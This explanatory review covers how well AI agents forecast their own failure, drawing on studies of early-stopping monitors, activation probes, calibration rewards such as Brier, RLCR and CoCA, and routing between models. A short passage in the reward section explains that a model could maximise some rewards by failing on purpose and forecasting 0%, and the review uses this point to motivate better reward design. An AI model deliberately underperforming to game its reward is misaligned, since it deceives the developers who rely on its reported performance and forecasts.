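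The researchers measured this with a "difficulty oracle", which forecasts each run from the same model's other attempts at the same task, without looking at the run itself. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945 on the SWE-agent recordings and 0.974 on SWE-rebench. Published monitors that read what the agent is doing often score 0.85 to 0.94, so knowing the task's failure rate is enough to match them. Outside software, the same kind of oracle had a median AUROC of 0.855 on tau2-bench, which has retail and telecom tasks.

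This oracle learns from earlier attempts at a task, so nobody could use it on a new one. Its scores show roughly how good a forecast made before the first step could be if it got every task's success rate right.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then trained predictors on the early part of each run, using features such as message lengths, error messages and repeated actions. They tested the predictors on tasks not used in training. The results for the SWE-agent recordings are below.

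| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text and repository, before the run | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Other attempts at the same task (oracle) | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The run-level signal grows as the run goes on. Fewer than half the runs lasted 20 turns, so some of the growth could come from shorter runs dropping out. But among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

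On SWE-rebench, the within-task AUROC stayed at chance level (0.49 to 0.50) for the first twenty turns, while the pooled AUROC was about 0.67. Anyone who saw only the pooled figure would have thought the monitor was working moderately well.

LiveClawBench labels each task with a difficulty tier and a domain, both assigned before any agent tried the task. Those labels alone predicted which runs would fail with a pooled AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for predictors that used information from the run itself.

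Existing monitors had the same weakness. EarlyEval, a system that stops evaluation runs early, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent did anything. After one step, its within-task AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52, which is about chance.

The researchers also found a flaw in how some studies time their checks. These studies test a monitor a quarter of the way through each run, a point nobody can locate until the run has ended. When the researchers rebuilt a monitor called Automata, its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark but 0.566 at a fixed turn, after it had seen about as much of the run. Used alone as a predictor, the final length of the run, which no live monitor can know, had an AUROC of 0.614.

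### Looking inside the agent

Activations might contain signs of coming failure that don't appear in the agent's text or actions. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this with the Laguna and Qwen3.6 recordings, which include the exact tokens each model processed. They replayed the runs, saved the activations at the end of the model's output after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, and trained linear probes at four layers.

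The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6 and 0.513 for Laguna, both close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The method seems sound, since the probes easily detected an outcome signal that the researchers had planted as a test. The Laguna data would probably have revealed a within-task AUROC of 0.554 or more, but a smaller signal could have been missed.

Probes could identify the repository from the activations almost perfectly, and they could also recover the length of the run. Three simple measures of length had a pooled AUROC for predicting failure 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best Laguna probe, but their within-task AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

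This seems to conflict with *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026), the paper that released these recordings. In that paper, linear probes predicted whether the agent's current code would pass its tests, with an AUROC of up to 0.83. They also did better than chance at predicting the state of the code up to about 25 steps later. Silva, Tu and Monperrus interpret this as the model anticipating programs it has not yet written.

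Two simpler explanations could account for much of this result. Silva and colleagues used no task in both training and testing, but they pooled scores across tasks, so a probe that recognized hard tasks would do well no matter how many steps ahead it predicted. Also, the median run had only two edits in 52 steps, so the code may often be the same 25 steps later, and predicting its future state would then only require knowing its present one.

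### Why strong models fail without warning

Early failures are easier to predict in weaker models. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.66 between a model's capability and how well its failed runs could be told apart from its successful ones. The within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model, and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The figures for individual models are uncertain, because the benchmark has only 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 60 per model. But the SWE-agent recordings show the same pattern, with a within-task AUROC after ten turns of 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one.

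A plausible reason, which the study doesn't test, is that weak agents fail visibly, by repeating a command or misusing a tool, while strong agents more often fail by writing a patch that looks sensible but contains a mistake.

Li and colleagues found that an agent's stated confidence was a poor guide until its web research was nearly finished. They attributed this to agents abandoning one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, 87% of runs included at least one such switch, and the average run had 8.5. Before the last switch, an agent's confidence had almost no correlation with whether its final answer was right. On command-line tasks, where agents switched less often, confidence halfway through was more informative, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78.

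Both findings suggest that a monitor should wait before raising alarms. FailFast–RestartSmart, a system with reported token savings of 15% to 20% on software tasks, raises none in the first 20 steps.

### Are some runs doomed from the start?

In *Doomed from the Start* (July 2026), Ruan, Huang and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They trained linear probes on three small models (1.7 to 7 billion parameters) in two simulated environments. In TextCraft, the agent crafts an item by following recipes, and in WebShop, it finds and buys a product that fits a request.

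After one round, the probes predicted failure in TextCraft with an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B was only 0.591 after one round but 0.896 after three. For Llama-3.2-3B, it was near chance in the early rounds.

Despite the paper's title, these forecasts are made at the end of the model's first action, not before the start. The probes read the model's state at that point, so they can use whatever it has just decided to do. TextCraft runs are also short. Across the experiments, over a third of runs ended within two rounds, so one round can be a large part of the whole attempt. One turn of a 50-step coding task provides much less information.

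The scores are also pooled across tasks, so a probe could score well by learning which kinds of task are hard. Ruan and colleagues never trained and tested a probe on the same task, but that only stops it from memorizing individual tasks. In TextCraft, a recipe with many steps is presumably harder, and the model can see that from the prompt. The researchers ran every task four or eight times, so their data could show how much of the signal is specific to individual runs, but they don't report this.

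Bulut ran this check on mathematics. He replicated an earlier result, in which probes predicted success after only four tokens of reasoning, using 128 competition problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had attempted 256 times each. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the original. He then scored the same probe separately within each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, and the AUROC fell to 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). It stayed near chance at all ten points he tested, up to 512 tokens.

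The pooled score also fell quickly, to about 0.55 after 32 tokens. Bulut attributes the drop to the activations, which mostly reflect the question at the first few tokens and less so as the model writes. If a probe had been detecting how the attempt was going, its score should have risen.

He did find a little run-level signal. A probe trained on differences within problems reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. In three of the 22 problems, a probe fitted to that problem alone could separate good attempts from bad after four tokens, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. The model rarely failed these problems. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning first. Some attempts therefore go wrong visibly from the start, but most failures on hard problems don't follow this pattern.

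A second result from Bulut shows how much can be predicted from the problem alone. He used DeepSeek-R1's other attempts at the same problem to predict whether each of 192,315 public answers from the model was correct. The AUROC was 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt.

The three studies are therefore compatible. We would expect a high score after one round if the probe mostly detects hard tasks, with some extra run-level signal because the models are weak and the runs are short. WebShop probably contains run-level signal, or at least something the model learns from the website, because a probe that only detected hard requests would not need three rounds. For strong coding agents, there is no good evidence of a useful run-level signal in the first few steps.

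### Predicting difficulty from the task

The difficulty oracle shows that knowing each task's exact success rate would allow a very good forecast, but estimating that rate without any attempts is much harder.

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) applies item response theory, which also produced the difficulty ratings for school mathematics problems, to agents instead of students. It first estimates agents' abilities and tasks' difficulties from public leaderboards. A language model then grades each task on features such as how much specialist knowledge it needs, and a linear model is fitted to predict difficulty from these grades and a numerical summary of the task's text. For a new task, the method combines the predicted difficulty with an agent's estimated ability to estimate that agent's chance of success.

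On SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC for new tasks was 0.841. That figure covers many agents, so a predictor can score well just by using how strong each agent is. Giving each agent its average success rate, regardless of the task, scored 0.718. The 0.841 also depends on using the reference solution and the tests, which a forecaster wouldn't have for a new bug. The middle column below is closest to a real forecast.

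| Benchmark | Agent's average only | Problem statement | Statement, repository, tests and solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.841 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.763 |
| GSO (speeding up programs) | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.787 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.792 |

Reading the problem statement adds about 0.06 on three of the benchmarks and nothing on GSO. Ge and colleagues also trained on three benchmarks and tested on another. The best-performing features, the language model's grades alone, reached only about 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO, compared with 0.57 and 0.64 for a predictor that used only each model's average.

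A self-forecast concerns one agent, so knowing which agents are strong doesn't help. The SWE-rebench recordings all use the same model, so they are the best guide to what a task description reveals about one agent. On these recordings, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.616 from the issue text and repository, and EarlyEval got up to 0.72. The stated forecasts from GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro were in the same range, although both models could also read the code.

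Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, show how misleading the many-agent AUROC can be. Their data cover 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, in areas including coding, web navigation, office work and cybersecurity. When they gave every task the same difficulty, the AUROC was still 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised it to 0.806, even though this can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

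The researchers therefore measured how well a predictor ranked tasks within a benchmark. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason about each task in up to 4,000 tokens, without attempting it. Smaller models then read that reasoning, and the researchers recorded how uncertain those models were about each next token. Long stretches of uncertainty, or a sudden rise, might mean something about the task is unusual or hard to work out.

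| Information used | Rank correlation, familiar benchmarks | Rank correlation, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| One model's uncertainty | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| Everything combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

A correlation of 0.4 is useful but not impressive. In a version of the analysis with slightly higher correlations, the predictor correctly identified the harder of two tasks 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60% of the time on a new one, compared with 50% for guessing. The authors estimate that it used about 4% of the tokens needed to run each task ten times.

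Some tasks are hard to forecast because their descriptions don't reveal what makes them difficult. Krsteski and Meyer's model rated one Django task about average in difficulty, but agents solved it only 9% of the time. OpenAI had already flagged this task because its prompt left out information the agent needed. The company examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59%. Such faults may be why Ge and colleagues made better predictions with access to the tests and the solution.

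### Spending a fixed budget

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs to test how much it helps to know which tasks are hard. In each simulation, a policy chose a task, and the software drew one of the recorded attempts at it at random, subtracted its tokens from a fixed budget and noted the outcome. Solved tasks left the pool. The score was the number of tasks solved before the budget ran out.

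The simplest policy took the tasks in turn. Another ranked them by expected successes per token, using a different model's success rates on the same tasks. With a budget of two million tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 53 tasks under the first policy and 167 under the second. It solved 173 under a policy that used its own true success rates. Across all the settings, ranking the tasks led to up to 3.5 times as many solved as taking them in turn.

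The ranking worked so well partly because the same tasks were hard for both models. The correlation between Laguna's and Qwen3.6's success rates was 0.86. The ranking worked less well when the models and tasks were less alike. On SWE-rebench, a policy that started with no information and learned from its own attempts solved 52.5 tasks, while one that started with results from the Llama models solved 46.1.

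The 3.5 figure is generous for other reasons too. The ranking used each task's average cost in the recorded runs, so some of the gain came from choosing cheap tasks rather than ones likely to succeed. A forecaster reading a new task wouldn't know its cost or another model's success rate on it, and the researchers didn't test a ranking based on task descriptions. Counting solved tasks also rewards a policy for avoiding hard ones. That measure suits a company with thousands of minor bugs and a small budget, but not one that needs a particular bug fixed.

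The researchers also tested using the rebuilt Automata monitor to stop runs early, after five turns. To make the test fair, they tuned the monitor's threshold on separate tasks. Stopping runs early without ranking the tasks did no better than working on them in rotation, and solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than a policy that allocated effort by expected success. Adding the monitor to that policy made almost no difference, changing the number of tasks solved by an average of between −4.2 and −0.6.

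In simulations of monitors with different accuracy, stopping early began to help on the Laguna runs at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and about 0.93 with five million. Real monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55 at that stage. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

A monitor probably has to be more accurate to be useful when the budget is small, because a policy that picks the easiest tasks starts few runs that will fail, leaving the monitor few failures to catch. Each false alarm also stops a run that would probably have succeeded.

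### A monitor that does save money

In *StopLoss* (October 2026), Liang, Ma and colleagues report savings from stopping coding agents early. They fine-tuned small models to read an agent's last three steps and predict whether the run would fail. For runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, the predictions at step five had an AUROC of about 0.64 on both SWE-bench Verified and part of SWE-bench Pro.

| Runs | Change in cost per solved task | Successful runs kept | Failing runs stopped |
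|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, SWE-bench Verified | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench Verified | +0.2% | 100% | 0% |

Savings were larger on SWE-bench Pro, at 24% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the monitor also stopped some runs that would have succeeded, 28% of them for GPT and 8% for Claude.

These results are consistent with the replay experiment because the baselines differ. Liang and colleagues compared their monitor with running every task to the end, whereas the replay experiment compared monitoring with a policy that already chose tasks well. Each model attempted each task only once, so w is zero and we can't tell from the AUROC whether the monitor recognizes failing runs or hard tasks. Their subset of SWE-bench Pro comes from only three repositories, which makes hard groups of tasks easier to recognize.

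If the monitor mostly recognizes hard tasks, a forecast could predict failure equally well without running the first five steps. Liang and colleagues didn't compare the monitor with such a forecast. Similarly, Ruan and colleagues cut the tokens generated by 60% in their best setting while aiming to keep 90% of successful runs, but they didn't test how many tokens they would have saved by skipping the hardest tasks from the start.

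## Can models be trained to forecast better?

Training can improve a model's forecasts, but the gains are often smaller than they look. It can bring the model's predicted chances of success close to its average success rate, and it usually also helps the model rank tasks by how likely it is to succeed. Simple recalibration can often correct the average just as well, and signals that take less compute sometimes rank tasks equally well.

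### Why rewarding success isn't enough

Developers train many reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Usually a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0.

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and must also state its probability of success, c. If its true chance is p, its expected reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. This doesn't depend on c, so a model with a 60% chance of success gets the same expected reward for stating 99% as for stating 60%.

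Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, but it then gave nearly every answer a 90% to 100% chance of being correct, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). On six other sets of questions, its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The same training left that error almost unchanged for OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, so it seems to preserve overconfidence more reliably than it increases it.

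### The Brier reward

Let Y be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The Brier reward is 1 − (c − Y)², so the model loses the squared error of its forecast. It earns 1 − (1 − c)² with probability p and 1 − c² with probability 1 − p:

expected reward = p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)(1 − c²)

= 1 − p + 2pc − c²

= 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The forecast appears only in the last term, which is zero when c = p and lowers the reward otherwise. Honest odds therefore earn the most. For a model with a 60% chance of success:

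| Stated odds | Reward after success | Reward after failure | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper, and some reasonable-looking rules are not. If the penalty were the absolute error instead of the squared error, the model's expected reward here would be 0.4 + 0.2c, which is highest when c is 100%. The Brier reward is quite flat near its maximum, so being off by ten points lowers the expected reward by only 0.01.

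### Rewarding the answer and the odds together

The derivation treats p as fixed, but a model that writes the answer can also change p. Under the Brier reward alone, it could earn the maximum by failing on purpose and forecasting 0%. Damani and colleagues therefore add the Brier penalty to the ordinary reward for a right answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

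reward = Y − (c − Y)²

When the model states the true probability p that its answer is right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Their theorem includes this result and also shows that, for any given answer, stating the true probability maximizes the expected reward.

The theorem also holds for other proper rules if, for an honest forecast, the penalty after a right answer exceeds the penalty after a wrong one by no more than the bonus for being right. With the Brier penalty, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, where p is the forecast probability of success, and this never exceeds the bonus of 1. The logarithmic penalty, which is also common, fails the condition because the difference grows without limit as p approaches zero. With a bonus of 1, a model with a 60% chance of success would expect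 a reward of −0.07 if it made an honest attempt and 0 if it deliberately failed and forecast 0%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to bonuses that vary with the stated probability and shows that the Brier penalty can't have more weight than correctness.

The theorem identifies the best behavior but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that in this kind of training, a model learns only from the confidence values it happens to produce. If it almost always outputs 95%, there are few chances to reward it for outputting 40%.

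In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. The model reasoned, answered, discussed its uncertainty, and then gave the probability that its answer was right. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training alone and with ordinary training plus a separate predictor of whether each answer was right.

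| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other sets | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary, plus linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary, plus a second 7B model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
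| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model's stated probabilities much better with almost no loss of accuracy. But its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, and stating 62% for every answer would have scored about 0.24. Most of the improvement over ordinary training, which scored 0.37, therefore came from matching average confidence to overall accuracy. The probe comparison is also a little unfair to the probe, which could use only the final layer.

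RLCR did less well on mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, it had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the second 7B model, and both had a calibration error of 0.10. RLCR matched the second model's AUROC only when the researchers first showed the model being trained 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written with help from DeepSeek-R1. That version's accuracy on other subjects fell to 44%, largely because it put stray numbers in its answers.

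Asking the model to discuss its uncertainty isn't enough to make it well calibrated. On HotpotQA, this reduced the ordinarily trained model's calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was just 0.09 even when it was told to skip the discussion.

### Moving the forecast to before the answer

RLCR scores a finished answer, so its results don't show how well a model can forecast failure before an attempt. After answering, the model can use signs that the attempt went badly, such as a doubtful step in its reasoning.

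The mathematics also holds for forecasts made before answering, because a model that has seen only the question maximizes the Brier reward by stating its success rate on that question. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this with a method called CoCA. The model writes its estimated chance of success in about ten tokens and then answers. CoCA compares the estimate with the model's success rate across a group of attempts at the same question. It applies the Brier reward only to the tokens that state the estimate, and the reward for correctness only to the answer.

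The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on mathematics and compared CoCA's AUROC with those of two predictors fitted to versions trained in the ordinary way: a small neural probe and a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model that took only the question as input.

| Model and test | Probe | Outside model | CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
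| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, facts | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

CoCA had the best AUROC in every comparison except mathematics with the largest model. The mathematics averages are uncertain because half the tests in them are 30-problem AIME contests. Models trained with CoCA were less accurate than ordinarily trained ones in eight of nine comparisons, usually by one to three points, though the smallest model lost ten points on code. The paper calls the accuracies comparable, which is fair for the two larger models.

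In a separate comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR's confidence estimates, given after the answer, better predicted which mathematics answers were correct than CoCA's, given before it (an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.73). CoCA's estimates were slightly better on code and factual questions. Waiting for the answer therefore helped only on mathematics, where RLCR generated about 840 tokens before giving its estimate.

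### Training an agent on the final outcome

In October 2026, Ashutosh Hathidara of the software company SAP applied the Brier reward to agents in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* The agents, based on Qwen2.5-7B, worked in ALFWorld (household chores described in text), TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop. After choosing each action, the agent estimated its chance of success for the whole run, and the software later scored each estimate against the final outcome.

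The offline experiments used recordings of the untrained agent. The model learned to reproduce the recorded actions and to predict how each recording ended. The table gives AUROCs over all steps of recordings kept out of training.

| Predictor | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model's odds | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Trained model's odds | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step count and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
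| Trained odds, after removing step count and length | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |
| Untrained model's token uncertainty | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |

The model learned less than the rise from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 suggests. Before training, it often gave no probability, and Hathidara counted each missing one as 50%. On steps where the untrained model did give a probability, its AUROC was already 0.61 in ALFWorld and 0.62 in TextWorld. In WebShop, it gave too few probabilities for a comparison.

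The step count and the length of the output, which don't measure the agent's confidence, predicted the outcome better than the trained odds in two environments. This is probably because failing runs tend to go on longer, so late steps mostly belong to failures. After Hathidara removed the part of the odds that these two measures could explain, the trained odds still did better than chance and the untrained odds didn't, so training added some predictive information. But the untrained model's average uncertainty about its own next tokens beat the trained odds in ALFWorld and came fairly close in the other two environments.

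Hathidara also compared six forms of reward in WebShop, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.88. Even the plain-error reward, which favors extreme odds, scored 0.84. This is consistent with the derivation, because AUROC measures only ranking.

### What the live agent learned

Hathidara then trained agents on their own live runs in ALFWorld. Each of the 120 training rounds used four tasks, with six attempts at each. Four versions of the Brier reward, with small extra terms to keep the odds spread out, reduced calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agents' success rate stayed at about 20%.

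Most of that gain came from learning the base rate. Only about 5% of steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs were longer. The average forecast fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, and forecasting the base rate at every step would have scored almost the same.

The ranking of early steps improved more convincingly. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for an agent rewarded only for writing its odds in the right format. At the first step alone, when the agent had chosen an action but hadn't seen its result, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In a separate check with sampling turned off, the untrained agent gave odds of exactly 50% at this step on all 64 tasks.

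The trained agent can partly predict from its first step which tasks it will fail, but it can hardly predict which attempts at the same task will fail. Hathidara's comparisons of such attempts gave first-step AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.60, none clearly different from chance. Only 15 to 20 tasks had both successes and failures, so the comparisons could have missed a small signal.

This is roughly what the training should produce. If all six attempts at a task fail, the Brier reward trains the model to give that task lower odds of success at every step, including the first. To learn to tell successful attempts from failing ones, the model needs tasks with mixed outcomes and some early sign of which attempt is going wrong.

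Judging by AUROC alone would overstate the practical gain. If a company attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest average odds over the first three steps, 36% of those attempts would succeed using the untrained agent's odds, and 35% to 36% using the trained agents' odds. Training mainly makes the information available a few steps sooner.

Live training in TextWorld gave little evidence of a run-level signal. The AUROC within tasks improved significantly in the first three steps, but only from 0.48 to 0.51, which is still about chance, and the agent rewarded only for format reached 0.52. A Qwen2.5-14B agent in ALFWorld improved from 0.70 to 0.73, a difference that could be noise. Live WebShop runs succeeded too rarely to show anything.

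### Larger models and simple recalibration

The best recent evidence on larger models comes from *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, October 2026). The paper tested Kimi K2.6, a large open model, and three Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters on medical diagnosis and on factual questions that require several documents. Before answering, each model chose between "answer now" and "seek more information", and the probability it gave to "answer now" served as its forecast.

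The SuffiCE method samples ten answers to each question and trains the forecast directly to match their success rate, without reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that when the correct target is known, direct training has the same optimum as reinforcement learning but avoids the noise from sampling forecasts.

The researchers also applied Platt scaling to the original forecasts, using the same training data. The Brier scores here compare forecasts with success rates rather than single outcomes.

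| Model and questions | Brier, original | Brier, Platt scaling | Brier, SuffiCE | AUROC, original or Platt | AUROC, SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, emergency patients | 0.219 | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.686 | 0.844 |
| Kimi K2.6, exam cases | 0.223 | 0.150 | 0.141 | 0.707 | 0.795 |
| Kimi K2.6, facts | 0.184 | 0.142 | 0.134 | 0.750 | 0.787 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, emergency patients | 0.127 | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.788 | 0.857 |
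| Qwen3.8-27B, exam cases | 0.143 | 0.126 | 0.091 | 0.744 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, facts | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.092 | 0.738 | 0.830 |

Platt scaling alone achieved more than four fifths of the improvement in Brier score for Kimi, and between a third and two thirds for Qwen3.8-27B. Fitting its two parameters takes almost no compute once the outcomes are available, so it makes sense to try it first. Only training improved the ranking, by 0.04 to 0.16.

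The researchers showed the models each problem several times with different evidence, which trained them to adjust their forecasts when information was missing. For a newborn with a blocked bowel, Qwen3.5-9B named the right disease in 20% of attempts from the history alone, 40% with an X-ray added, and 100% with a biopsy as well. It forecast success rates of 96%, 99% and 100% before training, and 50%, 51% and 97% afterward. The trained model was still too optimistic without the biopsy, but its forecasts now reflected how much the diagnosis depended on that test.

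Varying the evidence also makes a high AUROC easier to reach, because a forecaster can do well just by noticing that a file is nearly empty. Among emergency patients with the same kinds of evidence, the correlation between Kimi's forecasts and its success rate rose from 0.22 to 0.50. On the factual questions, it rose only from 0.16 to 0.22. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning, so these results are for answers given without reasoning first.

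Training a model to forecast its own success doesn't necessarily give it self-knowledge that another model couldn't learn. After Qwen3.8-27B was trained on Kimi's success rates, its Brier scores for predicting Kimi were at least as good as Kimi's own on all three sets. A company could therefore train a smaller model to forecast for its main model, which would avoid any loss of accuracy from training the main model to forecast. A 4-billion-parameter version did much worse than Kimi, so the smaller model still has to be fairly capable.

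## Are the forecasts good enough to choose which model does the task?

The forecasts are good enough to choose a model when the candidates differ widely in price and the aim is to save money. Routers that use these forecasts can perform as well as the most expensive model in a pool for much less money. But simply switching to a cheaper model often saves nearly as much, and no router tested so far is good at finding the one model that will solve a question the others get wrong.

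### The routing rule

Routing means sending each task to one of several models, or to one of several reasoning settings of the same model, before any of them attempts it. A common rule gives each candidate a score and picks the highest:

score = p − λc

Here p is the forecast chance of success, λ is the weight on cost, and c is the cost of an attempt, scaled so that the most expensive candidate costs 1. Suppose λ is 0.3, a small model costs 0.1 and a large one costs 1.

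| Task | Small model's forecast | Small model's score | Large model's forecast | Large model's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.60 | Small |
| Harder | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.8 | 0.50 | Large |

The large model gets the task only if its forecast is more than 27 percentage points higher, because the difference in cost is 0.9 and multiplying that by a λ of 0.3 gives 0.27. The choice of λ sets how much a success is worth relative to cost. At 0.3, one success is worth the cost of about 3.3 attempts by the large model.

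Only the difference between forecasts matters when choosing a model, so overconfidence does harm when it varies between models but not when it raises every forecast equally. For example, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B forecast the same chance of success on the website-login task, so a router would pick the cheaper one, even though Qwen always failed.

### A test on mathematics

Lugoloobi and colleagues applied this rule to five candidates: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. A candidate succeeded if the majority vote over its five answers was correct. Each candidate had its own probe, which supplied p. The costs are for running a whole test set at a hosting company's prices.

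| Test set | GPT-OSS-20B, high | A cheaper single model | Probe router | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92.0%, $40.00 | 91.4%, $11.78 (GPT-OSS, medium) | 92.1%, $12.56 | 95.7%, $6.44 |
| AIME 2025 | 93.3%, $1.74 | 83.3%, $0.49 (GPT-OSS, medium) | 93.3%, $1.13 | 93.3%, $0.55 |
| GSM8K | 94.4%, $2.14 | 94.5%, $0.43 (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | 94.5%, $0.47 | 97.8%, $0.42 |

The paper's main routing result is that the router matched the strongest candidate on MATH at about 70% lower cost. But using the medium setting for every problem also costs about 70% less and loses only 0.6 points. Most of the saving therefore comes from avoiding the high setting, which costs more than three times as much as medium and is barely more accurate. Compared with always using medium, the router gets about 35 more correct answers out of 5,000, for slightly more money.

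A simpler version of the router gives a fairer estimate of the saving. It sends a problem to Qwen2.5-Math-7B if a probe predicts at least a 60% chance that the model will solve it, and otherwise to GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning effort. This matched the accuracy of using GPT-OSS-20B at medium for every problem, about 91%, at 17% lower cost.

The AIME result looks better, because no cheaper candidate came close to 93.3%. Lugoloobi and colleagues report a 37% saving, though their dollar figures give about 35%. With only 30 problems, the result could easily be luck. The high setting solved 28 and the medium setting 25, and no candidate solved the other two. To match the high setting, the router mainly had to send it the three problems that medium would have missed. It sent 16 problems to the high setting, and a random 16 would have included all three about one time in seven.

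On GSM8K, the cheap mathematics model was as accurate as any other candidate. The paper describes the router as choosing that model, but at the setting in the table, the router sent it only 47% of problems and sent 49% to GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort. The router was as accurate as always using the mathematics model and cost a little more.

These router results also come from favorable values of λ. The researchers tried many values and reported how each did on the test problems, but a company would have to choose one before seeing the results. The table uses 0.10 for MATH, 0.04 for the AIME and 0.53 for GSM8K. With λ at either 0.08 or 0.20, the router solved two fewer AIME problems than the high setting did.

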